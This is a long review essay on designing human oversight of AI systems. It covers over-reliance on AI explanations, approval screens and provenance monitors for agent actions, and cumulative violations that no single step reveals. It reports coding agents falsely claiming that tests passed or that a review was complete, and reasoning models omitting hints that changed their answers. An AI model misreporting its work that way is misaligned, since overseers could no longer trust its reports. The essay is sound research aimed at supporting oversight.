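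Warnings did not prevent over-reliance. The screen carried warnings in several places that the AI's material could be misleading, and the confidence figure marked these verdicts as doubtful, with labels such as "low (65%)". People who saw the verdict with this figure still did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. The verdict alone caused no clear harm, but this doesn't establish that adding the figure made things worse, because a statistically significant effect in one group and not in another doesn't show that the two groups differed.

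The researchers then showed the screen with search results and quotations to 264 people to collect more answers per sentence. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set from 89.3% to 91.3%. Part of that rise may come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round with more practised workers, routing reached 90.3% without any assistance. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they scored, so the benefit from routing might be smaller on a new set.

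By that later round, individual unaided workers' accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference on the uncertain sentences. Showing people everything, including the verdicts and confidence, reduced their odds of a correct answer by about 27%. Perhaps the workers had learned to find good sources themselves, so the quotations saved them little work, but a wrong verdict could still mislead them.

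### Explanations and wrong rejections

The DeepMind experiment concerned facts that people could look up. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on a task that depends more on judgment. In it, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether early-stage proposals were good enough for the next round of a competition. The 48 proposals were real entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose.

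Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes a study in which evaluators made some decisions without AI, some with only a pass-or-reject recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and some with the same recommendation and a written rationale. A panel of four experts set the standard for judging these decisions. Evaluators made the same choice as the AI about 75% of the time when they saw its recommendation and 54% of the time when they didn't.

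*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the latest version of the study, which found that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale. Rationales made evaluators especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, which substantially increased rejections of proposals the experts would have advanced. Evaluators also made fewer "productive overrides", the researchers' term for correctly rejecting the AI's advice.

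In the 2025 conference paper, people did better with an AI recommendation than without one, whether or not it came with a rationale, but adding the rationale brought no further improvement. The rationale didn't help in either version of the paper, but the versions differ on whether it cancelled the benefit of the recommendation.

Okoone reports that the rationales also reduced the number of weak proposals that evaluators let through. At least part of this effect came from evaluators becoming more willing to reject proposals, which signal detection theory calls a shift in response bias. The researchers suggest that this caution might be useful in fraud detection or compliance checks, where letting a bad case through can do more harm than refusing a good one. But a bank that used explanations this way could refuse more honest customers without getting better at recognising fraud.

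Four experts judged which rejections were wrong. They thought that those proposals deserved another look, which doesn't mean that the projects would have succeeded.

### Laypeople and doctors

Whether an explanation misleads people may depend on how much they already know. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested this with photographs of skin conditions in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them.

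Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing else, and the others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how accuracy changed compared with the same people's judgments without the AI.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 photographs |
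| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| With written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The written explanation produced the largest average improvement and the largest loss when the AI was wrong. The average came out ahead because the AI was usually right. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. If q is the share of cases that the AI gets right, the explanation raises average accuracy only when

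4.8 × q > 6.5 × (1 − q),

or when q is above about 58%. At the AI's actual accuracy of 83%, the explanation added 2.9 points, though Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in final accuracy between the displays. On a set like DeepMind's uncertain sentences, where the AI was right 60.5% of the time, the same effects would add only 0.3 points.

So a designer who sends reviewers only the AI's doubtful cases may lose most of the benefit of explaining them. The calculation also weights both kinds of mistake equally. If the reviewer's job is to catch the AI's errors, the 21-point loss matters more than the average.

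The explanations presented ambiguous features as clear more often than they described features that weren't there, which was rare. In one case the AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for a melanoma, and the explanation said that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A layperson could see some asymmetry in the photograph and feel that it confirmed the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues note that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone, so a more tentative explanation might do less harm.

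Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues ran a separate set of experiments on four kinds of support and concluded, in a revision from August 2026, that no single kind works for every task. They reported that the differences between the four were not statistically significant (p = 0.055) and dropped their earlier claim of a "persuasion paradox". The experiments had at first seemed to show a similar danger. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when they saw an explanation and 37.5% when they saw only the estimated probability that the answer was right.

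In Xu and colleagues' second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Wrong AI advice barely changed their accuracy, whichever display they saw. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the physicians did best with only a prediction. They gained 25.8 points that way and 17.7 with the written explanation, but DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that the difference was not significant.

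The doctors' resistance to bad advice may be less impressive than it sounds, because their first diagnosis, made before they saw the AI's advice, was right only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice therefore had few chances to change a correct diagnosis. To address this, the researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more often than the physicians did.

But the researchers counted people as deferential if they were right only on photographs that the AI also got right. A doctor who ignored the AI could easily fall into this group. Each participant saw two or three photographs with wrong AI advice, and someone with an 11.5% chance of naming each condition correctly would get all of them wrong about three-quarters of the time. The difference between doctors and students may therefore partly reflect how much dermatology they knew.

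Written explanations also helped the physicians judge when their diagnoses were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who can tell which of her diagnoses may be wrong can send those patients to a specialist.

Both doctors and laypeople tended to defer more to the AI when they saw its answer first. Designers can avoid this by delaying the answer. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw written explanations first.

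### People who avoid explanations

If a designer tries to reduce these risks by hiding the explanation until the reviewer asks for it, the people who most need it may not ask. In Chan's main experiment, participants acting as loan officers decided how to divide a real, interest-free $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had rated as riskier. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation when they had the option.

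Some participants earned a larger bonus if the borrowers repaid. They were more eager than others to see the ratings and more likely to avoid the explanation, especially when they knew it might involve race or gender. In one version that drew attention to fairness, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than people whose pay didn't depend on repayment. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, this gap almost disappeared. These participants apparently wanted to avoid learning that the profitable choice might also be discriminatory.

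People can also misjudge the value of an explanation. Chan asked participants what they would pay to learn whether the employment gap had caused the "high risk" label. He then told them about the certificate, which made the answer more useful because they could discount the label if the gap had caused it. Their offers fell by 25.6%, and rose (by 23.7%) only when Chan walked them through this reasoning.

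An "explain" button is therefore a poor safeguard against discrimination when reviewers' pay depends on the outcome. Chan recommends that organisations change reviewers' incentives and have them document how they use explanations. An organisation could also give the explanations to an auditor whose pay doesn't depend on how many loans borrowers repay. For facts that reviewers already have, the screen could show a specific question, such as "Do you know why this applicant was out of work from 2022 to 2024?" Chan didn't test either design.

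### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Researchers have proposed that explanations help when they make the AI's answer easier to check. In a 2023 study, Vasconcelos and colleagues treated over-reliance partly as a choice about effort. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos describes an earlier experiment in which people could check an AI's answer by reading a passage themselves or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. Both took about the same effort, so it was unsurprising that people just accepted the answer. She argues that people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task. Fok and Weld similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations are useful to the extent that they let people verify the answer.

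An explanation that points the reviewer to the evidence lowers c, the time a check takes, in the earlier inequality for a single check, (1 − q) × L > c. Suppose an AI reads a 60-page lease and reports that the tenant can leave after 12 months. It is right 90% of the time (q = 0.9), and a mistake would take three hours to sort out (L = 3 hours). A check is then worthwhile only if it takes less than 10% of three hours, or 18 minutes. Rereading the lease would take an hour, so the reviewer accepts the answer without checking. If the AI links to the clause it relied on, checking becomes worthwhile because the reviewer can read the clause in two minutes.

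A paragraph about how the AI weighed the lease's terms would not shorten the hour-long check. It might make the AI seem thorough, raising the reviewer's estimate of q and giving her even less reason to check. The two-minute check using the link would miss another clause on page 48 that cancels the first one. The designer therefore has to consider both how long a check takes and which errors it can catch.

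Several results fit this account. DeepMind's quotations saved inexperienced people the work of finding sources, but stopped helping once people had more practice. The opposing arguments, which contained twice as much text as the next longest display, didn't help. A dermatologist can quickly compare a statement about a mole's border with the photograph and with years of similar cases, while a layperson would have to learn dermatology first.

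The proposal experiment is also consistent with this. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an early version of that study by Lane and colleagues, separated objective criteria, which evaluators could check against the application, from subjective ones, such as the quality of an idea. Seeing a rationale made people follow the AI 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, but made no difference on objective ones. An evaluator can quickly check whether a proposal has a working prototype, but has no quick way to check a claim that it lacks originality.

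Other results fit less well. DeepMind's full display contained the same quotations as the successful one, so it made checking just as easy, but people still relied too heavily on the AI. The verdict also seems to have made it easier not to check at all, so a designer can't predict an explanation's effect only from how easy it makes checking. The effect also depends on how easy it is to accept the answer without reading further, and a clear verdict makes that almost effortless.

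The similar photographs in the skin experiment were easy to compare, but when the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 17.0 points with them, compared with 14.6 with the prediction alone. All the photographs had the same diagnosis as the AI's prediction. If the AI mistakes a harmless mole for melanoma, a person who sees only melanomas beside it will probably notice the resemblances. A fairer check would include similar-looking harmless moles, so that people could see which group the new one resembled more. Xu and colleagues didn't test this, but the example shows that genuine evidence can mislead when the AI selects only what supports its answer.

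The behavior of Chan's loan officers is even harder to explain by effort. They could choose to see the AI's explanation, and many avoided it because of what they might learn. The formula would still fit if c included that discomfort, but a shorter or clearer explanation wouldn't reduce the discomfort.

The account gives designers a reason to apply the earlier test for screen items to each sentence of an explanation and ask whether the reviewer can check it. "The invoice total is £400 more than the sum of its lines" passes because the reviewer can add up the lines, but "The invoice shows an unusual overall pattern" fails. The designer could require every factual statement to link to a source and leave out any that don't.

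### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

However carefully a reviewer checks an explanation, the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the result. In the skin experiment they couldn't have been, because one model classified the photograph and a separate language model then wrote the rationale. The language model could describe features that a dermatologist would consider, but it had no access to whatever had led the first model to its answer.

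Even when the same language model produces both the answer and the explanation, the stated reasons may not match the calculations behind the answer, because the model generates the explanation by predicting likely text. Lane and colleagues therefore describe GPT-4's rationales as plausible narratives rather than insights into how the model worked. Communications of the ACM raises a similar concern about separately generated explanations, which a system may select because they sound plausible rather than because they are accurate.

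Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites evidence that these chains do not faithfully represent the model's computations, even though they look like a record of how it reached its answer. People still use the chains, or summaries of them, to decide whether to trust an answer.

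Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) measured how often models' reasoning mentions hints that changed their answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer with no sign that the hint had changed it. Both models date from early 2025, so current models may have different rates.

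An explanation can pass a thorough check even if it omits the AI's main reason. Suppose an AI recommends rejecting a job applicant mainly because of the university she attended, but its explanation is only that she has never managed a team. The reviewer confirms this from her CV and approves the rejection, unaware that the university mattered. An auditor could detect the university's influence by changing only the university on a set of CVs and running the AI again. If the recommendations change, the university affects them, even if the explanations don't mention it.

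Designers should therefore claim only what they can support on the screen. With a simple points system, like the Dutch benefits model, a program can read from the calculation exactly which factors raised a score and by how much, so the heading "Why this score is high" would be accurate. That heading would be misleading above a paragraph from a language model, because the paragraph may not describe how the AI reached its result. A better heading would be "Points the AI raised, to check against the file", which makes it clear what the reviewer should do with the paragraph.

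This matters most when the explanation is sent outside the organisation. If the rejected applicant receives a letter about her lack of management experience, she may spend her appeal describing a team she once led, and her university will still count against her. A lender that must give accurate reasons faces the same problem, because a language model can easily write a reason that is specific but wrong. Before sending a reason, the organisation needs to confirm that changing the stated fact would change the decision.

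## Presenting an AI agent's long record of actions

A reviewer often can't check an AI's stated reasons, but the software that runs an agent can record a trace of each file it opens and each command it runs, whether or not the agent mentions them. These traces are hard to review because they are long. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 coding sessions by real developers and found a median of 59 actions per session. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, had agents do research for an average of 84 minutes, and each run left about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other items for a person to make sense of.

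An approval prompt that shows only the next action avoids this problem, but it can hide the fact in the trace that makes the action harmful.

### Harm that no single step reveals

In the invoice case, the request is to send report.csv to the auditor, an approved recipient. It is harmful only because the agent earlier copied raw invoice rows into the file, although the user had asked only for totals.

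Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier events. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. Showing the recipient's address in large type would help a reviewer notice the forbidden payment but not the problem with the invoices.

Approving every step separately might not help either. The agent had to read the invoices to do its job, and writing the rows into a file sent nothing outside the company. The harm comes from the combination of where the file's contents came from, where the file is going and what the user ruled out. Those facts are in the trace, the pending action and the original request, so a reviewer who sees only one of these can't put them together.

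### The four approval screens

In the experiment introduced in the first section, Hossain and colleagues used four approval screens to test how much of this material reviewers need. The 80 volunteers made 960 decisions in total on requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Some of the requests came at the end of a 12-step task.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time | Comprehension |
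| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 57.1% |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 67.9% |
| User's instructions and a time-ordered log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 76.7% |
| Same facts, arranged around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 81.7% |

People took more than twice as long with the log and its added facts as with the short description. They also reported a higher workload, averaging 44.3 on a standard questionnaire, compared with 27.3 for the short description.

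The last two screens contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of arrangement. The last screen stated the combined effect but didn't label the request a violation, so people still had to check that effect against the user's instructions.

The benefit of the new arrangement is uncertain. The intervals for the differences in unsafe approvals, comprehension and legitimate approvals all include zero. Only the interval for time saved excludes zero, and only barely (about 5 seconds per decision, with an interval of 0.1 to 11.0 seconds).

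For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests (23%) with each screen. That is about the same as the last screen's overall rate. People using the log did better on these requests than on the others, but this could easily be chance with so few cases. Hossain and colleagues nonetheless see the result as a failure of the last screen. They suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and propose adding a small diagram or a step-by-step account.

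### The same screens in a day of 1,000 actions

In the running example, an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 10 are harmful. A reviewer who performed like these volunteers would approve about 5.5 of the harmful actions with the short description and about 2.4 with the last screen. But with the last screen, the reviewer would also refuse about 140 harmless actions instead of 82, and at the median pace the work would take 9.2 hours instead of 4.5.

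So stopping each additional harmful action would mean about 19 more wrong refusals and an extra hour and a half of the reviewer's time. That is worthwhile if the action would leak a customer database, but not if it would put a meeting in the wrong calendar.

The designer can reserve the last screen for actions flagged by the detector from the earlier section. The detector sends the reviewer 108 actions a day, nine of them harmful. Using the last screen to review only those 108 would take about an hour and stop 6.8 harmful actions. Reviewing all 1,000 actions with the short description would take 4.5 hours and stop 4.5 harmful actions.

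These figures assume, probably wrongly, that people behave the same way when 1% of requests are harmful as when half are. On average, half the requests that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers saw were harmful, so they had good reason to be suspicious. They also made only 12 decisions each in about 20 minutes, too few for much approval fatigue to set in. A reviewer who sees one harmful request in a hundred will probably approve more readily, and so miss more harmful requests but raise fewer false alarms.

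Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose reviewers became so relaxed that they refused only 2% of harmless actions, whichever screen they used, but could still tell harmful actions from harmless ones as well as the volunteers could. They would stop about 2.1 of the 10 harmful actions with the short description and 3.9 with the last screen, which is better but still less than half.

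Even this assumes reviewers keep reading. A longer screen gives bored reviewers more to skip, although they may be least likely to skip a single sentence just above the buttons. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing different shares of harmful requests, which they did not do in their own experiment.

### Summaries of the process and lists of requirements

Reviewers also have to judge an agent's finished work, and the record of its actions may run to dozens of steps and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of this problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser to carry out tasks. Its standard display shows the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

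In the first study, people ran tasks themselves with this standard display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant, who was ordering a pizza, believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, although only two had been added.

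Participants called the display wordy and repetitive, so the researchers made three shorter summaries. A flowchart showed the main steps in order. A short text described the answer and how the agent got it, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. In the second study, people used these summaries to judge answers from finished runs, and could still open the full trace.

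| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Average time per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments. Each summary also came with different questions, so the errors may have been easier to spot in some sets. People spent longer with the requirements, which may have helped too.

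Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake. It can show that the agent followed a sensible plan, in which it opened the aquarium's website, looked up prices and multiplied them by the number of visits, but it won't show that one of the prices was a guess. A list that includes "uses the listed youth price" directs the reviewer to that price.

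But some participants found that the list presented the facts without their context, and they went back to the full trace eight times when using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the linked text.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore linked the list to the trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took people to the relevant text and screenshot. A green check mark meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was unknown whether it had, and a red cross meant something contradicted the requirement. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard display. Half the answers were wrong.

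People judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new interface and 72.9% with the standard one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The gain came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the standard interface but accepted with the new one.

People who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old, but with so few people this difference could be chance. When people missed an error, they were more confident in their wrong judgment with the new interface, rating their confidence 4.82 out of 7 instead of 3.64. The interval for this effect only just excludes zero, but the result is worrying for an interface that makes checking easier.

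The green check marks may be partly to blame, as the researchers suggest. A green mark beside a requirement gives people a reason not to check it themselves. One participant said the mark made the agent seem 100% confident. A designer could keep the yellow and red marks and drop the green ones, though this study didn't test that. The design may also be better than the accuracy figures suggest, because participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves with either interface.

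### Finding a fact and noticing an error

Other new displays have produced larger improvements, but on an easier task. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, drew coding agents' traces as branching diagrams. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about ten traces. With the diagrams, they got 95% right and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the ordinary log. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, had eight people look up facts in traces, using either an existing dashboard or a new display that separated different kinds of action and showed a timeline. With the new display, they were 38% faster and got 93% right instead of 80%.

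People in both studies had a question to answer, so they had something to look for, unlike a reviewer who doesn't suspect a problem. The diagrams also marked failed steps in red, which is useful when a command crashes. But every step in the invoice case succeeded, including the one that copied the raw rows, so the diagram would have shown no red.

Suh and colleagues studied a different kind of information, the options that an agent considered but didn't pursue. An average run contained 22 options that the agent had put off and six that it had ruled out. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one run in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer, and another in a workspace that added a tree of the agent's decisions. The chat contained the same abandoned options, but people had trouble finding them in the text. Their median rating for how well they understood the agent's decisions was 6.0 with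 the tree and 3.8 without it. Several picked an abandoned option as their own next experiment.

This is good evidence that the tree makes options easier to find, but weak evidence that it would help people catch more mistakes. The ratings are self-reported, and participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study felt more confident without catching more errors. Some of the 14 researchers also said both interfaces were equally useful for judging whether the findings answered their question.

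### What to put on the screen

Hossain and colleagues derive four rules for approval screens: quote the user's restriction, show the exact action, state the combined effect, and let the reviewer check every claim. The Microsoft studies add the agent's assumptions and what it failed to find, both of which a list of actions tends to hide. The example below shows one way to apply all of this to the invoice case. The assumption and the missing invoices are invented.

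| Part of the screen | In the invoice case | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's limit | "Summary totals only" | The original request, word for word |
| The exact action | Send report.csv to the auditor | The pending tool call |
| The combined effect | The auditor would receive a file built from raw invoice rows | Recorded events |
| Assumptions | The agent counted invoices in euros at today's exchange rate | The agent's calculation |
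| Not found | Two of the 40 invoices on the supplier's list | The agent's file searches |
| Links | The steps where the agent selected the rows and wrote the file | The trace |

Quoting the limit saves the reviewer from relying on memory or on the agent's paraphrase. The system can only quote a limit it has kept, and current products handle such limits differently. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most either asked for approval often or relied on an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. In ChatGPT's agent mode, the researchers couldn't set any permission rules for the remote browser. With a product like that, the screen would have to take the limit from the user's request.

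The review screen should take the exact action it shows from the command that will run. If the agent changes the recipient or the attachment after the reviewer approves, the system needs to request approval again, because the reviewer approved a different action.

Assumptions matter most when the user would have chosen differently. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents could get a different price, and only two participants noticed. Asking about every assumption would exhaust the user, so a reasonable compromise is to list the assumptions with the result, starting with those that would change the answer most if they were wrong.

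"Not found" also needs to look different from "no". If the agent searched for a cancellation fee and found no mention of one, there may still be a fee, so "no cancellation fee" in the summary would overstate what the agent found.

### Who should write the summary

The agent is the obvious candidate to summarize its actions, since it already writes a report when it finishes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these reports with the logs and found that the average report referred to 9.4% of the actions. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a report that covered every action would be as long as the log.

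The selection of what to report is a bigger problem. An agent's report tended to match its actions when it kept to its stated plan, but the further it departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead. The report is therefore most likely to mislead users about the agent's steps when the agent has done something they didn't expect. The study measured only the types and order of actions, so it can't show why this happens or whether the reported results were wrong.

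Some claims had no support in the trace. One agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had uploaded its changes to a shared repository, but the trace contained no upload.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports by hand and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of claims that agents had admitted were wrong after users challenged them, overstated success was the most common kind, at 69%. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code threw away every instruction it was supposed to run. Sorting out such a problem took an average of 4.3 more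 messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time.

Both studies drew on the same collection of sessions, so they don't confirm each other independently, but a controlled test also supports their findings. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, to review sets of files that would have fit within their working memory and report how they had scoped the review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single distinctive line.

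In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent's report explicitly claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% the agent didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. A reviewer who relied on the report couldn't tell the two kinds of review apart.

*Babysitting AI Agents*, a 2026 study of users' complaints, counted 679 reports of agents misdescribing their own actions, including one where an agent said it had updated 15 files but had missed one. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found serious mismatches between description and code in only 1.7% of agents' proposed code changes. Those changes took 3.5 times as long to merge. Because the study compared descriptions with code, it might have missed other false claims, such as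 an agent saying it had run the tests when it hadn't.

For these reasons, the statements a reviewer relies on should come from recorded events wherever possible. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users, who doubted agents' summaries and preferred to see observable actions. The agent can still write a report, but the screen should label it as the agent's account and link its claims to the trace.

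Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that an agent's claims about results need different links from its claims about actions. The claim "I edited the billing file" can link to the edit. The claim "The billing error is fixed" needs a link to a test that checked it. If the record contains no such test, the screen can mark the claim as unverified.

### Building the summary from recorded events

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this for approval requests. A recorder captures each command the agent issues and its effects, and ignores the agent's own description. The monitor then tracks where each file's contents may have come from. When the agent writes a new file after reading others, the file inherits all their sources:

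sources(new file) ⊇ sources(input 1) ∪ sources(input 2) ∪ …

In the invoice case, report.csv inherits the raw invoices as a source. When the agent asks to send the file, the monitor works out what sending it would do and checks that against the user's limit. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is too incomplete to tell, "unknown".

The rule is cautious, because a file inherits a source even if the agent copied nothing from it. A correct file of totals also has the raw invoices as a source, since the agent had to add them up. So a file's sources alone can't distinguish the harmful file from the one the user asked for. The monitor also has to check how the agent made the file, and the reviewer should be able to open the file.

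In a test with 120 harmful requests and 120 harmless ones, the monitor detected 107 of the harmful requests, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It wrongly flagged five of the harmless ones. It caught 69 of the 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of earlier events, and 51 when some events were missing from the record. When they removed the comparison with the user's limit, it caught 30 and its false flags tripled to 15, so a general warning about sensitive data is a poor substitute for the user's instruction.

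Some useful parts of a summary, such as the agent's assumptions, aren't recorded as events. A trace can record that the agent used a price of $20 and that no page it opened contained that price, but somebody has to recognise this as an assumption. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote their lists by hand. A working product would need a second AI to write them, so reviewers would still have to trust an AI's account to some extent.

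The evidence on whether an AI can do this checking is mixed. Yang and colleagues built a checker that uses the model GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in an agent's report with the trace. It scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when given a one-line request instead. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a smaller, older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. It judged 67% of a sample of 99 claims to be supported, while a person reading the same logs accepted only 36%. Designers who use an AI checker should compare a sample of its verdicts with the trace by hand, looking especially for claims it accepted without enough support.

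### When the summary is wrong

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment with people, every statement of the combined effect was correct, but in use some will be wrong or missing. If the monitor performed as it did in the test, and reviewers approved every harmful request that it missed or couldn't classify, the unsafe approval rate for the last screen would rise from 24.2% to about 32%. That is about the same rate as with the plain log, so a few wrong or missing statements could cancel the whole apparent benefit of including them.

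Reviewers might well behave this way. If the monitor doesn't know that report.csv contains raw rows, the screen will show an ordinary file going to an approved recipient, and the reviewer will have less reason to read the log than with no summary at all. The third Microsoft study contained errors of this kind because the researchers wrote the requirement list from the agent's own trace. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the list showed a green check mark. People missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with this list and were more confident about the ones they missed.

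Links to the evidence help only if the reviewer follows them, and they can't lead to an event that the recorder never captured. For example, if the agent runs a script and the recorder can't detect which files the script opens, a link to the script won't show which files it read.

Hossain and colleagues therefore keep "unknown" separate from "allowed", and suggest sending the unknown cases to a person with a note saying what is missing. At the rates in their test, a reviewer would get about 17 of the 1,000 actions a day, few enough to investigate properly. The number would grow quickly if the recorder missed many events. For the invoice file, the line above the buttons would read "The source of this file's contents is unknown", and the reviewer could open the file before deciding.

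## Getting reviewers to form their own judgment before they decide

A reviewer can have all the right facts on the screen and still accept the AI's answer without using them. Designers can try to prevent this with methods called cognitive forcing, which change when the answer appears or what the reviewer has to do before accepting it. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a doctor who is about to settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind.

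The table shows six versions for an officer who reviews benefit claims with an AI's help.

| Method | What the officer does | Cost in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging first | Records a decision from the file, then sees the AI's answer and can change her own | A full unaided review, plus the comparison |
| Delay | Waits a fixed time for the AI's answer | The wait, on every case |
| On request | Clicks to see the AI's answer | A click |
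| Written reason | Writes down why she is approving or refusing | Perhaps half a minute of typing |
| Question about the case | Answers something specific, such as which document proves the claimant's income | However long it takes to find out |
| Counter-argument | Reads the best case against the answer she is about to give | Reading time, plus any checking |

### Meals and carbohydrates

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, introduced cognitive forcing to research on AI advice. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, the workers picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, and its suggestions were right for 75% of the meals. For the others, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so it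 suggested replacing a different ingredient.

Some designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The three forcing designs made people decide alone before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The table shows how often people found the main source of carbohydrates.

| Design | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
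| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 42% | 49% | n/a |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, its suggestions made people less accurate, and the forcing designs reversed a little under half of that loss. But overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that people with forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right, finding the source in about 67% of those meals instead of 72%. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people judge first over simply making them wait.

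People rated the forcing designs as more complex but were only slightly less keen to use them (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), a difference that could be due to chance. Across all the designs, however, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the ones they liked and trusted least. A designer who chooses a screen by asking reviewers which they prefer may therefore pick the one that lets the most errors through.

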